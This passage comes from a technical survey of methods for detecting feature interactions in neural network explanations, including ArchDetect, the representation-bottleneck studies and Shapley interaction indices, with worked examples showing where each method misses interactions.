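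Squaring has drawbacks too. It discards the sign, so the score no longer shows whether the joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum of the separate ones. It also gives a lot of weight to rare large values. A mixed difference of 10 in one context out of 100, and 0 in the rest, has the same mean square as a mixed difference of 1 in all of them. If the classifier reacts erratically to masks, errors of opposite sign tend to cancel in a signed average, but their squares add up. Oh averages over sampled replacement values instead of contexts, encounters the same cancellation, and reports the mean absolute value alongside the signed mean. For ranking pairs, squares or absolute values seem safer, because missing a strong interaction is worse than overrating a noisy one.

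### Which contexts to sample

The obvious procedure is to weight every context equally. The thorough version of Tsang and colleagues' detector does this by averaging the squared mixed difference over random contexts that keep each of the other features with probability one half. For long inputs, this sampling almost never tests a pair in a nearly intact or nearly empty input. With 200 features, for example, a context nearly always keeps between 80 and 120 of the other 198.

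The Shapley interaction index instead gives every context *size* the same total weight. This choice can change a signed score. For four-feature parity, f = x₁x₂x₃x₄, with the same kind of input and baseline, Δ₁₂ is +4 when both other features are removed, −4 when just one of them remains (two contexts), and +4 when both remain. The mean is 0 with equal weight per context and (4 − 4 + 4)/3, or about 1.33, with equal weight per size. The mean square is 16 under both weightings.

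ArchDetect uses neither weighting and tests only the empty and the full context. With 200 features, random sampling would practically never draw either one, so they are not a random sample for estimating the average that Tsang and colleagues set out to estimate. The shortcut therefore needs another justification, which may come from measurements of how interaction strength varies with context size.

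### Interaction strength by context size

The tool for these measurements is the *multi-order interaction*, the signed average of the mixed difference over all contexts of one size m:

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) = average of Δij(S) over all S with |S| = m

Here m runs from 0 to n − 2. The word "order" can be misleading, because I⁽ᵐ⁾ always concerns a pair of features and m counts the other features in the context. For f = x₁x₂, the mixed difference is the same in every context, so I⁽ᵐ⁾ is the same at every order even though only two features interact.

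Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, compared the strength of interactions across orders. Their measure J⁽ᵐ⁾ is the average of |I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j)| over pairs and inputs, divided by the mean over all orders, so a value above 1 means that interactions of order m are stronger than average for that network. They measured convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets) on three image collections, and two small networks on tables with 10 and 12 columns. They used the log-odds of the true class as the output and replaced missing patches with the average pixel value.

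An exact calculation was infeasible for images, so the experiment used samples. For each network, it used 50 correctly classified images, 200 pairs of patches per image, and, for each pair, 100 random contexts of each of 13 sizes. The patches in a pair were at most two patches apart, because neighbouring patches usually interact more strongly.

The curves were roughly U-shaped. J⁽ᵐ⁾ was usually high when fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the features were present, and low when about half were. Deng and colleagues called this the *representation bottleneck*. The rise when most features were present was stronger for tabular data than for images.

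Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the measurements on a much wider range of models:

| Type of model | Models | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNets, GoogLeNet | CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet |
| Vision transformers | ViT, DeiT, PVT, TNT, Swin | Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet |
| Networks for 3D point clouds | DGCNN, GCNN, PointConv, PointNet, PointNet++ | ModelNet10, ShapeNet |
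| Language models | BERT, DistilBERT, XLNet, ALBERT | SST-2 (film reviews), AG News, CoLA (acceptability of sentences) |
| Plain networks for tables | Two, with 5 and 8 layers | Census incomes, TV commercials |

They report the same U shape throughout. It appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and stayed until the end of training.

### Why the middle is weak

Deng and colleagues offer a proof that training itself favours interactions of very low and very high order. The proof starts from the identity that the change in output from the baseline to the full input equals the sum of the features' separate effects plus a weighted sum of all the multi-order interactions, where order m has weight (n − 1 − m)/(n(n − 1)). Training changes the network's parameters along the gradient of the output, and the identity splits this gradient into one part for each pair of features and each order.

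Now I⁽ᵐ⁾ is an average over C(n−2, m) contexts, the number of ways to choose m features from n − 2. Its gradient is therefore an average of that many gradients. Suppose these are independent, average out to zero and all have the same variance σ². Then their average has a typical size of σ/√C(n−2, m), and the strength with which training acts on order m is proportional to

F⁽ᵐ⁾ = (n − m − 1)/(n(n − 1)) × 1/√C(n−2, m)

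There is one empty context and one full context but an enormous number of sizes and combinations in between, so the gradients for middle orders mostly cancel. The 2025 paper illustrates this with a picture of a bird. Contexts of intermediate size may contain just the tail, part of the body or only background, and their gradients point in different directions.

The formula fits poorly at realistic input sizes. With n = 200, F is more than a hundred million times smaller at m = 10 than at m = 0, while the measured curves are still high at m = 10. Deng and colleagues therefore replace n with a much smaller number n′, arguing that networks learn redundant features. With n′ = 10, for example, F is 0.07 of its m = 0 value at m = 4 and 0.11 at m = 8, so the curve is at least a lopsided U. But because n′ is adjustable, the close match they report between the theoretical and measured curves is not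 a strong test of the theory.

In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) reject the argument made in the 2021 paper. They note that for inputs with 100 or more features, the formula implies that training has almost no effect except in the very smallest contexts, yet networks do well on problems such as protein docking that need larger contexts. They blame the assumption that the gradients have the same distribution at every context size, and argue that the distribution depends on the size, the data and the architecture.

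Their measurements are a bigger problem for the proof. When they reproduced the curves for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the ends were already stronger than the middle before training, and training changed the curves little. MLP-Mixer, an image network not limited to small neighbourhoods, started from a similar curve and ended with a much smoother one. If an untrained network has the U shape, the cancellation of gradients during training can't be the main cause of that shape. Wu and colleagues point to the small filters of convolutional networks, which favour local patterns.

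The U shape is not universal either. Wu and colleagues also measured networks that predict properties of molecules. They treated atoms as features and removed an atom by deleting it and its bonds. Before training, interactions were strongest in small contexts. After training on the QM8 dataset, the EGNN network's interactions were strongest when between 50% and 80% of the atoms were present. This fits chemistry, where groups of several atoms often determine how a molecule behaves.

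Training methods can also strengthen middle-order interactions. In *masked image modelling*, a network learns to reconstruct hidden patches of images before it learns to classify. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared such networks with ones trained from random starting values. The pretrained vision transformer had stronger interactions in contexts of about 5% to 50% of the patches, and the pretrained ResNet-50 in contexts of about 10% to 55%. *MogaNet* (2022) reports a convolutional architecture that models middle-order interactions better than its competitors.

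### What the signed average hides

J⁽ᵐ⁾ averages the signed mixed differences over contexts before taking the absolute value. Low values of J⁽ᵐ⁾ for middle values of m can therefore mean that the mixed differences are small, or that they are large and cancel.

Parity shows how far apart the two can be. Add 19 features that the function x₁x₂x₃ ignores, so that n = 22. A context of size m is drawn from 20 features, and a fraction m/20 of such contexts contain feature 3. These give Δ₁₂ = +4 and the rest give −4, so

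I⁽ᵐ⁾(1, 2) = 4 × (m/10 − 1)

This average is −4 in the empty context, 0 at m = 10 and +4 in the full context. Its absolute value falls linearly to zero and then rises again, and the only other interacting pairs, (1, 3) and (2, 3), behave the same way. By the J⁽ᵐ⁾ measure, this function has a perfect bottleneck, but the mixed difference is 4 or −4 in all of the million or so contexts.

Deng and colleagues' proof has the same limitation. It assumes that the gradient of a single mixed difference is just as large in a half-full context as in an empty one, and only the average shrinks. Even if the proof is right, it gives no reason to expect a detector that squares each mixed difference to find less in half-full contexts. Measuring the mean square of the mixed differences at each context size on the same networks would settle the matter without additional runs of the classifier.

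### Whether the two extremes are enough

The bottleneck measurements give some support to testing only the empty and the full context. Signed interactions tend to be strongest near those extremes in many types of network, and each extreme has only one context, so there are no values of opposite sign to cancel in an average. The full context also keeps the input close to the training data, since at most two features are missing, and this advantage doesn't depend on the U shape. Most random contexts leave out about half the features, so the output may reflect the mask more than the pair.

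However, these measurements are averages over pairs and images, and a detector has to find the particular pairs that matter in one input. If one pair in a hundred has a mixed difference of 5 in half-full contexts and the others have none, the average is only 0.05. The high ends of the curves also cover more than the two contexts that ArchDetect tests. In a 200-patch image, up to a tenth of the features is anywhere from 0 to 20 patches, and an interaction that needs five surrounding patches does not appear when there are none.

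Redundant evidence can hide an interaction from both extremes. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog either by its body or by an ear and a nose within the outline of a head:

f = max(ear × nose × outline, body)

Each feature is 1 if visible and 0 if not. In the full context, the body is enough for an output of 1, so removing the ear, the nose or both changes nothing and Δ = 0. In the empty context, neither the body nor the outline is visible, so all four outputs are 0 and Δ = 0. Δ equals 1 only when the outline is visible and the body is not. A detector that tests only the full and empty contexts therefore gives the ear and the nose a score of zero, even though they are part of a sufficient reason for the prediction. Photographs often contain several sufficient clues, so cases like this are probably not rare.

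A network's reliance on mid-sized contexts also depends on its training. In 2021, Deng and colleagues used an extra training objective to strengthen interactions in a chosen range of context sizes. They drew a random set of 30% of the patches inside a random set of 70%, multiplied the output on the smaller set by 7/3, and subtracted it from the output on the larger one. The separate effects of the patches cancel on average, which leaves interactions, and the network had to classify the image from this difference. VGG-16 trained this way reached 90.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 90.50% with normal training. AlexNet lost more, falling from 56.00% to 53.88% on Tiny-ImageNet. A network can evidently classify nearly as well with strong interactions in mid-sized contexts, and for such a network the two extreme contexts would be a poor choice.

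Finally, the curves depend on the mask. Deng and colleagues filled missing patches with an average colour, and their convolutional networks may have reacted to these patches much as ResNet-50 did to black ones in Jain and colleagues' experiments. If the output barely responds to the visible patches, mixed differences will be small whatever the network does with intact images. Masking may also explain Li and colleagues' result, since a network trained to fill in hidden patches has seen many half-masked images and may respond to them more sensibly. However, the vision transformers in the 2025 study also had U-shaped curves, and transformers can handle missing patches better, so masking is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

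A practical compromise is to rank all pairs by their mixed differences with the other features all present and all masked, then test some pairs, including low-ranked ones, in a few dozen contexts where about half of the other features are present. Thirty such contexts take at most 120 model runs per pair. If the squared mixed differences are much larger in these contexts than at the two extremes, the ranking has probably missed some interactions. Repeating the test with a second baseline helps show whether the masking caused the discrepancy.

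## ArchDetect: testing every pair in two contexts

ArchDetect computes the mixed difference of every pair of features twice, once with all the other features kept and once with all of them removed. It then ranks the pairs and joins the strongest into groups. Tsang and colleagues built the detector to supply these groups to ArchAttribute, whose scores add up to the whole change in output only if the groups do not interact with one another.

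### The procedure

1. Split the input into p features and choose a baseline. In text the features are tokens. In images they are *superpixels*, patches of similar neighbouring pixels that count as one feature each. Tsang and colleagues cut them out with a program called Quickshift.
2. Run the classifier on the original input, on each version with one feature removed, and on each version with two features removed.
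3. Run it on the baseline, on each version with only one feature kept, and on each version with only two kept.
4. For each pair i and j, compute the mixed difference in the full context, v(all) − v(all but i) − v(all but j) + v(all but i and j), and in the empty context, v(i and j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅).
5. Square the two mixed differences and average them. This is the pair's score.
6. Rank the pairs by score and keep those above a threshold.
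7. Merge kept pairs that share a feature until no two groups overlap. Every remaining feature becomes a group of one.

The invented logits from the earlier example are −2.0 for "not very good", −1.5 for "not good", and 0 for both "very" alone and the baseline.

| Pair | Δ with the third word removed | Δ with the third word kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good | −3.0 | −4.5 | 14.625 |
| not, very | 0 | −1.5 | 1.125 |
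| very, good | +1.0 | −0.5 | 0.625 |

If the threshold keeps only the top pair, the groups are "not … good" and "very". ArchAttribute gives them −1.5 and 0, which add up to −1.5 rather than the phrase's total effect of −2.0. If the threshold keeps the top two pairs, all three words merge into one group, because both pairs contain "not", and that group gets −2.0.

The procedure needs few runs because the pairs share most of them. Each pair adds only two new inputs, the one that lacks just that pair and the one that keeps just that pair. That makes p(p − 1) runs. The versions that remove or keep a single feature add 2p, and the original input and the baseline add 2, so the total is p² + p + 2. An input with 20 features takes 422 runs. Without sharing, the 190 pairs would take 1,520, and running every version of the input would take 1,048,576. (The formula holds from five features upwards, where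 it gives 32, which is every version there is. With fewer features some of the versions coincide.)

Merging relies on every pair inside a larger interacting group also interacting. If ArchDetect finds all those pairs, joining them recovers the group without testing three or more features at once. But merging can also group features that don't all interact together. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) both interact, so the rule merges all three features, although they have no three-way interaction. Tsang and colleagues accept this because non-overlapping groups are simpler to display and ArchAttribute's sum requires them.

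### Why these two contexts

The full context is meant to catch combinations of features that are responsible for the output on this input. In the earlier cat example, any two of ear, nose and fur interact as long as the third is present. Likewise, if a rule requires 20 features, any two of them interact in the full context because the other 18 are present.

The empty context is included because ArchAttribute scores a group by placing it alone on the baseline. If two features interact there but are in different groups, the scores will not add up. Tsang and colleagues also argue that the empty context provides one standard reference for ranking all pairs.

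The empty context matters when evidence is redundant. Suppose a classifier's output falls by 1 if a review contains any of the words "bad", "terrible", "awful" and "horrible", and additional ones make no difference. In a review with all four, removing any two leaves two others, so the mixed difference in the full context is 0 for every pair. In the empty context it is −1 − (−1) − (−1) + 0 = +1. Using only the full context, the detector would leave the four words separate, and ArchAttribute would give each −1, a total of −4 for a drop of 1. With both contexts, every pair scores 0.5, so the detector merges the words and ArchAttribute gives the group −1.

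### An estimate of what?

Tsang and colleagues present the two-context score as an estimate of the thorough average over random contexts. The two can be very far apart.

If a classifier outputs 1 when 20 particular features are all present and −1 otherwise, the mixed difference for any two of those features in the full context is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, and its square is 4. In the empty context all four outputs are −1, so the mixed difference is 0. ArchDetect averages the two squares, which gives a score of 2. In a random context, the mixed difference is nonzero only if the other 18 features are all present, which has probability 1 in 262,144. The average square over all contexts is therefore 4/262,144, or about 0.000015.

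ArchDetect's score is arguably more useful than the average over all contexts. Suppose another pair of features has a mixed difference of 0.01 in every context. Averaging the squared differences over all contexts gives that pair 0.0001 and ranks it above the pairs in the 20-feature rule, even though the rule changes the output by 2 and the other pair changes it by only 0.01. ArchDetect ranks the rule's pairs higher. But its choice of contexts is a judgement about which altered inputs matter for explaining a prediction, and it needs to be justified as such.

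### What Assumption 5 excludes

Tsang and colleagues justify testing only two contexts with Assumption 5 in their paper. They assume that mixing input and baseline values within a group of more than three features does not make the group interact as a whole. The limit is three because a pair in a group of three has only one other member, and the two contexts cover both its input value and its baseline value.

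They argue that a placeholder has no meaning. In "bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" with underscores as the baseline, they see no reason why "bad", "terrible", "horrible" and an underscore in place of "awful" should have a special joint effect. Any such effect a detector reported would probably be spurious.

A reviewer of the ArchDetect paper called the assumption "suspect" and gave the example "not a very good movie", where "a very good" and "not … very" each have a joint effect while the other words are blank. Tsang and colleagues replied that ArchDetect's two contexts capture both interactions, and that the assumption excludes only effects in which the blanks take part.

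That is reasonable as far as it goes, but the absence of a word can be a genuine condition. "Good" is praise if there is no "not" nearby. How much this matters depends on how many such conditions a rule has. Suppose the output is 1 when certain features are present and certain others absent, and 0 otherwise. Working out the mixed differences gives:

| Rule | Pairs with a non-zero score | Result after merging |
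|---|---|---|
| Any number present, none absent | All | The whole group |
| None present, any number absent | All | The whole group |
| Several present, one absent | At least those with the absent feature | The whole group |
| Two present, two absent | The present pair and the absent pair | Two separate pairs |
| Three or more present, two absent | The absent pair | One pair, the rest alone |
| Three or more present, three or more absent | None | Nothing |

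So one condition on absence causes no problems, even though a rule that requires three features present and one absent already violates the assumption. Problems begin when a rule requires two features present and two absent.

Under the rule "1 and 2 present, 3 and 4 absent", features 1 and 2 have a mixed difference of 1 in the empty context, where 3 and 4 are absent. Features 3 and 4 have a mixed difference of 1 in the full context, where 1 and 2 are present. Both pairs score 0.5. Features 1 and 3 interact only when 2 is present and 4 is absent. Neither context has that combination, so the pair scores 0, as do 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 2 and 4. ArchDetect therefore reports two unrelated pairs and never the group of four, while the thorough average gives all six pairs a score of 0.25.

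The error also affects attribution. ArchAttribute gives the pair (1, 2) a score of 1, because the rule holds when only those two features are present, and it gives (3, 4) a score of 0. The scores sum to 1, but they should sum to 0 because the output is 0 on both the original input and the baseline.

### Rules that neither context reveals

Another reviewer proposed a harder case with 40 features, ten of which take part in a component that returns 1 if exactly half of those ten are present. The ten clearly interact, but the reviewer doubted that the method would find them.

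It does not. Suppose the component returns 0 otherwise. In the full context, a pair's four outputs come from inputs with ten, nine, nine and eight of the features, so Δ = 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0. In the empty context, the inputs have two, one, one and zero features, so Δ is again 0 and all 45 pairs score zero.

The interaction appears only in between. If three of the other eight features are present, adding both members of the pair makes five, and Δ = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If four are present, adding either member makes five and adding both makes six, so Δ = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. If five are present, Δ = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. There are 56, 70 and 56 such contexts among the 256, and the thorough score is

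(56 × 1 + 70 × 4 + 56 × 1) / 256 ≈ 1.53

Tsang and colleagues conceded that this example violates their assumption, but they questioned whether it makes sense for a rule to set conditions on both present and absent features. They suggested that an interaction among just the five present features might be meaningful enough.

That reply is weaker if the example is changed slightly, so that the output is 1 when *at least* five of the ten features are present. No feature has to be absent now, and the rule is quite natural, since a classifier may well become confident once enough evidence is visible. All four outputs are 1 in the full context and 0 in the empty context, so every pair still scores zero, but the thorough score is (56 + 70)/256, or about 0.49. The same happens with any rule of the form "at least k of n" if k is at least 3 and at most n − 2, for example when a classifier recognises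 an animal from any three of five body parts.

A real network is smoother than these rules, so its pairs would rarely score exactly zero, but they could still score low enough to fall far down the ranking.

### The synthetic test

Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect on four functions of 40 features whose interactions they knew. Every feature was 1 in the input and −1 in the baseline, and every function included the plain sum of all the features, which adds no interactions. The rest was as follows:

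- F1 adds products of pairs among features 1 to 10, and products of features 11 to 20 with features 21 to 30.
- F2 adds two AND rules, one that requires features 1 to 20 to be present and one that requires features 11 to 30.
- F3 is like F2, except that its first rule requires features 1 to 20 to be absent.
- F4 has a rule that requires features 1 and 2 to be present and 3 to be absent, plus the AND rule on features 11 to 30.

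The measure is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-interacting one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has an AUC of about 0.5. The comparison includes two-way ANOVA, a classical test based on group averages, and Neural Interaction Detection, which looks for interactions in the weights of a trained network.

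| Function | ArchDetect | STII | SII | Neural Interaction Detection | Integrated Hessians | Two-way ANOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| F2 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 | – | 0.51 |
| F3 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.54 | – | 0.51 |
| F4 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 | – | 0.55 |

These figures come from the conference proceedings. An earlier preprint by Tsang and colleagues had lower scores for STII (0.50, 0.53 and 0.51 on F2, F3 and F4) and slightly different ones for Neural Interaction Detection. STII's score on F3 rose from 0.53 to 0.78 between the two versions, which suggests that the competing methods' results depend a good deal on how they are run. The near-chance scores of the Shapley indices are probably due to sampling too, since the exact SII of a pair inside a 20-feature AND is not zero.

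ArchDetect's perfect scores are weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere, because Tsang and colleagues state that they wrote the functions to suit its contexts. F2 needs the full context. F3 needs the full context for one rule and the empty context for the other. F4 mixes present and absent features, but in a group of three, the largest size for which the two contexts are guaranteed to be enough. ArchDetect gets perfect scores on these functions because, by definition, pairs inside the rules get a positive score and all others get exactly zero.

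The same arithmetic gives the AUC for functions that are not in the table. With the reviewer's five-of-ten component, every pair would tie at zero and the AUC would be 0.5. With the rule "1 and 2 present, 3 and 4 absent", two of the six interacting pairs would rank first and the other four would tie with the non-interacting pairs, for an AUC of about 0.67. The table does show that ArchDetect finds large AND rules that the other methods missed in Tsang and colleagues' runs.

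### Would more contexts change the ranking?

The true interactions in real classifiers are unknown, so Tsang and colleagues tested whether adding contexts would change which pairs ranked highest. They added contexts one at a time, averaged each pair's squared mixed differences over the contexts so far, and took the top 5 or top 10 pairs. *Redundancy* is the share of those pairs that were also on the list before the latest context was added. One sequence of contexts began with the full and the empty context and continued with random ones, while another was random from the start. They ran both sequences on the test sentences of a film-review collection with BERT and on 100 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-152, a convolutional network.

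In the sequence that began with the full context and then the empty one, the overlap was very low when the empty context was added, much lower than between two random contexts. It jumped when a random third context was added and soon levelled off. Tsang and colleagues take this as support for stopping at two contexts and for Assumption 5.

But part of the stability comes from using a running average. The nth context has a weight of only 1/n, so each new context tends to shift the scores less than the one before. Suppose a pair's scores in different contexts were unrelated random numbers with the same spread. The correlation between the average over n − 1 contexts and the average over n would be √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.71 for n = 2, 0.82 for n = 3 and 0.95 for n = 10. The lists would overlap more and more even though the scores in one context didn't help predict those in the next.

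If mixed differences are larger at the extremes than in half-full contexts, adding a random third context changes the scores too little to reorder the pairs. In the 20-feature AND, it would almost certainly add zero to every pair's score, so the overlap would be perfect, which is the right outcome there. But a pair that interacts only moderately, and only in half-full contexts, would also stay off the list, and its absence would count as stability.

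The low overlap at n = 2 is the more informative result, because averaging tends to increase overlap. The full and empty contexts give largely different pairs, so neither can replace the other. A better test of the assumption would rank the pairs using only these two contexts, rank them again using only a large set of random contexts, and compare the two lists. Judging by the published results, nobody has done this for these classifiers.

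### Dropping the empty context

In the doctoral dissertation *Interpretable machine learning models via feature interaction discovery*, which includes the method, Tsang (2020) compared the groups that ArchDetect finds with and without the empty context on ten film-review sentences and ten photographs. Removing the empty context changed the number of groups in nine of the ten photographs. The number rose from one to four for a picture of a Great Dane and fell from two to one for a picture of a spider monkey.

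Tsang concludes that the interactions tend to involve more salient words and image patches when the detector includes the empty context. This is a judgement by eye, and the classifier may not rely on the words and patches that look salient to a person. The comparison does confirm that including the second context changes the groups, which is consistent with the low overlap in the redundancy test.

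The reviewer who proposed the five-of-ten function also pointed out that the paper tested its two methods together without showing which one improved the explanations, and asked to see ArchAttribute used with other detectors. Tsang and colleagues agreed and published side-by-side pictures of the groups from several detectors, again without scores. Their main numerical comparisons on BERT and ResNet-152 use phrases and image segments that people had already marked, so they measure ArchAttribute and don't test whether ArchDetect finds the right pairs.

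### No rule for the threshold

In a real network, nearly every pair has a nonzero mixed difference, however small, so without a threshold step 7 would merge all the features into one group. ArchAttribute would give that group an attribution of v(all) − v(∅), which satisfies completeness but doesn't explain the prediction.

Two reviewers of the paper by Tsang and colleagues asked how large a score must be to count as an interaction, and the meta-review lists the choice of threshold among the points to discuss in the final version. The final version gives no rule for choosing it. For its illustrations, it keeps the top three pairs in a sentence and the top five in an image. Three pairs can join at most four words into a group, and five pairs at most six patches, so a 20-feature rule could never show up as a group. Keeping a fixed number of pairs also guarantees that some appear, even if the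 classifier is almost additive on that input.

Tsang and colleagues instead offer a slider that lets the user vary the number of pairs and watch groups form. In their example, a review calls a film predictable, "but it jumps through the expected hoops with style and even some depth". With no pairs, "predictable" and "but" have negative scores. Once the slider includes the pairs that link them to "jumps" and "with style", the merged group has a positive score. Moving the slider is fast because the detector runs only once. However, the user decides how many pairs to include, and a user who stops when the picture looks right is selecting for plausible explanations.

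MADEX, an earlier detector that Tsang describes in the dissertation, does have an automatic rule for choosing how many interactions to keep. MADEX runs the classifier on thousands of random versions of the input and ranks candidate interactions. It then fits a linear model to the outputs and adds the interactions as product terms, in order of rank, until the model's predictions stop improving. Adding these interactions reduced the model's mean squared error from 0.080 to 0.004 for a sentiment classifier and from 1.9 to 0.9 for ResNet-152. Tsang and colleagues suggested to the reviewers that the same idea could work with ArchDetect, by fitting the model to the outputs that ArchDetect has already collected. However, those outputs all come from inputs with at most two features removed or at most two kept, so a model could fit them well and still be wrong about all the inputs in between.

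A check based on completeness takes fewer runs. For each number of pairs kept, it adds up the ArchAttribute scores of the merged groups and compares the sum with v(all) − v(∅). In "not very good", the gap is 0.5 with one pair and 0 with two, which is a reason to keep two. The check takes at most one extra run per merged group, and it can reveal some interactions that ArchDetect misses. With the rule "at least five of ten", the ten separate scores sum to 0 while the output changes by 1. With the rule "exactly five of ten", the sum and the output change are both 0, so the check misses the interaction.

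## Shapley interaction indices used as detectors

ArchDetect computes the mixed difference for each pair of features in two contexts and squares the results. Shapley interaction indices average the mixed difference over every possible context and keep its sign. They come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should divide what they win together.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a game's winnings among individual players. A player's Shapley value is the change in the total when that player joins, averaged over all possible joining orders. Explanation methods treat the features as players and v(S) as the total. In the invented "not bad" example, "not" changes the logit by −0.5 if it joins first and by +3.0 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is +1.25. For "bad" the changes are −2.0 and +1.5, an average of −0.25. The two values add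 up to +1.0, the logit of the whole phrase, but each includes half of the mixed difference of 3.5, and neither shows that the words interact. An interaction index gives the pair its own score.

### Four averages of the mixed difference

Keep each of the other features with probability t, independently, and let D(t) be the average of Δij over such random contexts. At t = 0 the context is empty and at t = 1 it is full. The four common indices are all averages of D(t), and they differ only in which values of t they favour:

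- The *Shapley interaction index* (SII), which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined for groups of any size in 1999, weights all values of t equally.
- The *Shapley–Taylor index* (STII) has weight 2(1 − t), which favours sparse contexts.
- *Faith-Shap* has weight 6t(1 − t), which favours contexts that are about half full.
- The *Banzhaf interaction index* uses t = 1/2 alone, which gives every context the same weight. It is the signed counterpart of Tsang and colleagues' thorough average.

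In the same notation, ArchDetect's score is (D(0)² + D(1)²)/2.

For an input with n features, each index is a weighted sum of Δij(S) over all contexts S. The table gives the weight of a context with s features, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The last column gives each index as a sum over all groups that contain the pair, where a group of size g contributes only a fraction of its Möbius coefficient.

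| Index | Weight of one context of size s | Fraction of a size-g group's Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| SII | 1 / [(n − 1) C(n − 2, s)] | 1/(g − 1) |
| STII | 2 / [n C(n − 1, s)] | 2/[g(g − 1)] |
| Faith-Shap | 6 (s + 1)! (n − s − 1)! / (n + 1)! | 6/[g(g + 1)] |
| Banzhaf | 1 / 2^(n − 2) | 1/2^(g − 2) |

For g = 2 every fraction is 1. If a model has no interactions beyond pairs, the four indices therefore agree.

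SII and STII can also be described using random orderings of the features, and *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines STII this way. SII treats the pair as a single player, shuffles it with the other features, and computes the mixed difference with the features ahead of the pair as the context. STII keeps i and j separate and uses the features that come before both. The earlier of two separate features tends to come sooner than a joined pair would, so STII favours sparse contexts.

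### The axioms behind them

The four indices satisfy the same three axioms. Linearity means that the score for a sum of two functions is the sum of their scores. Symmetry means that relabelling the features only relabels the scores. The dummy axiom means that a feature has no interactions if it adds the same amount in every context.

*Faith-Shap* (2022) lists the axioms that then uniquely determine each index. SII needs the *recursive* axiom, which defines the score of a pair i and j as the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. For "not" and "bad" that is 3.0 − (−0.5) = 3.5. The Banzhaf interaction index satisfies the same axiom but starts from the Banzhaf value, which weights every set of other players equally.

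Neither index satisfies *efficiency*, which requires the scores of all single features and pairs to add up to v(all) − v(∅). Take a rule that raises the output from −1 to 1 only when all 20 of its features are present. Each feature has a Shapley value of 0.1, so together the single features account for the whole change of 2. The 190 pairs have SII scores of 2/19 each, which add another 20. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the lack of efficiency can amplify interactions or give them seemingly wrong signs, and they replace the recursive axiom with efficiency.

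Efficiency alone doesn't determine a unique index. Dhamdhere and colleagues add an *interaction distribution* axiom about functions whose output changes only when every member of some group of features is present. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes such a function as a single pure interaction. If scores go up to size k, the axiom requires a score of zero for any set of fewer than k features strictly inside the group. With k = 2, a single feature's score is just v(i) − v(∅), and the pair scores include everything that larger groups contribute. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) notes that this axiom favours the largest size scored.

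Faith-Shap keeps the efficiency axiom but replaces the interaction distribution axiom with *faithfulness*. It uses weighted least squares to fit a function with single-feature and pairwise terms to v over all 2^n versions of the input, requiring an exact match on the original and the baseline. The coefficients of this function are the scores.

These differences matter less for detection than for attribution, because a ranking needs only the order of the scores. The variant k-SII satisfies efficiency, which SII does not, but Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) note in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* that it leaves the scores for the largest interaction size unchanged. If pairs are the largest size, k-SII and SII rank them identically.

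### Hard cases

A detector based on one of these indices computes it for every pair of features and ranks the pairs by absolute value, so that strong negative interactions count as much as strong positive ones. But it takes the absolute value after averaging over coalitions, so a pair whose interaction is positive in some coalitions and negative in others can still rank low.

The table gives exact scores for any pair inside each rule. The two counting rules output 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, while the output of the 20-feature rule jumps from −1 to 1. The last two columns show squared scores, so their sizes are not comparable with those in the other columns.

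| Rule | SII | STII | Faith-Shap | Banzhaf | ArchDetect | Mean squared Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-feature parity | 0 | −1.33 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Exactly 5 of 10 present | 0 | 0 | −0.012 | −0.11 | 0 | 1.53 |
| At least 5 of 10 present | 0 | 0.022 | −0.006 | −0.055 | 0 | 0.49 |
| All of 20 present | 0.105 | 0.0105 | 0.029 | 0.000008 | 2 | 0.000015 |

For parity, SII weights the mixed differences of −4 and +4 equally, so they cancel. STII gives the empty context two thirds of the weight, so its score is −8/3 + 4/3 = −4/3. This nonzero score is mostly luck, since if Δ were −4 without the third feature and +8 with it, STII would be zero and SII would be +2.

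The counting rules show a more systematic blind spot. Suppose the output depends only on how many features are present, and call it g(m) for m features. Then Δ in a context of size m is g(m + 2) − 2g(m + 1) + g(m). SII adds these up over all sizes with equal weight, so nearly everything cancels:

SII = [g(n) − g(n − 1) − g(1) + g(0)] / (n − 1)

When a classifier's output depends only on how many features are present, the Shapley interaction index (SII) of a pair depends only on the outputs with none, one, all but one and all of the features present. SII is therefore exactly zero for every pair for any "at least k of n" rule with k between 2 and n − 1.

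The STII values follow from efficiency. Each single feature gets g(1) − g(0), and the pairs divide what is left equally. When the rule is "exactly five", the output is 0 with none, one or all ten of the features present, so every pair gets 0. When the rule is "at least five", the 45 pairs share a change of 1 and get 1/45 each. They would get the same 1/45 for any threshold from two to ten, so STII detects the interaction but doesn't show where the threshold lies.

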